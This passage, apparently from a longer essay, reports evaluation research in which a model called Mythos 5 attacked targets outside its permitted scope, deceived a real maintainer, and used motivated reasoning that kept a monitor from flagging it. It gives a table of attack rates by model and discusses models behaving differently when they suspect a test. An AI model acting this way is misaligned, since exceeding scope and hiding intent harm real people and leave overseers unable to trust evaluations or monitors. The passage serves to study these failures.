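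Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. They point out that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the errors they catalogued also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and readers are less likely to find an argument clearly invalid when its conclusion is true. Running the same questions on a project with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model's errors follow its goal or only reflect a tendency to suspect a simulation.

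Motivated reasoning also makes a model's written reasoning less useful to people who monitor it. Anthropic found that in a separate incident its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

To measure how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated security challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target. When a model did not go through with an attack, they recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

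| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main stated reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
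| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but if their stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult. It might do worse where attacking is easier. May's distinction between performance and competence in verdicts therefore applies to conduct too. However, the stated reasons come from written reasoning and share its weaknesses. Running GPT-5.5 again without the practical barriers would be a better check.

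### When a system recognises a test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 on these challenges, but they were also much more likely to notice that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful only because they recognised the test.

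A laboratory could greatly underestimate how often a model attacks if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of laboratory runs, the laboratory will measure an attack rate of 6%. If it suspects a test in only 1% of runs in its ordinary work, its attack rate there will be about 59%.

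Believing that the surroundings are simulated could have the opposite effect, because a model might do things to fictional people that it would not do to real ones. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Still, a model that attacks only when it thinks nobody is real could harm real people when it is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI's internal traffic was real work, yet OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of it. Mythos 5 made the same mistake about the maintainer.

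Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. A model that can tell them apart might still behave the same way in both, so researchers also need to know whether recognising a test changes the model's conduct. If they can find the pattern of activations that represents being in a test, they could suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This result makes it harder to attribute all of a model's good behaviour in tests to regard for other people.

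### Judging well and acting badly

People also fail to act on their judgements. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger, but this made no significant difference to whether they offered help.

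Hardly anyone would conclude that the hurried students didn't know they should help a sick man. Similarly, the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is not enough to show that it lacked moral judgement. A standard that required perfect agreement between words and conduct would again exclude most people. Mythos 5's gap was more serious, however, because the students failed to help while hurrying past, whereas Mythos 5 kept up an elaborate deception against somebody it could correctly describe as a real person.

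Such a failure has at least three possible explanations. The system might lack the judgement, and not see that the act is wrong. It might have the judgement but lack the motivation, and see that the act is wrong but do it anyway, as some philosophers suspect of psychopaths. Or it might have both but fail to apply them, because in the middle of a task it never considers whether the act is wrong. Darley and Batson thought that some of their hurried students had not realised at the time that the man needed help, while others had noticed him and felt torn.

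A lack of judgement does not fit the replays well, because Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked. A failure to apply judgement fits many of the runs better. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But this can't fully explain the attacks, because in some runs models considered the harm and later attacked anyway. Their judgement also seems to have shifted as they worked. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

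Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. They also suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by pausing a run, asking the model whether the next step would harm a real person, and leaving the answer in its working record. If the model then stopped, it could already make the judgement and only needed prompting. If it answered that the step would hurt someone but took it anyway, the problem would be that the judgement influenced its actions too little compared with the task. The experimenter could then look inside the model to see whether the pattern for harm was absent or present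 without effect.
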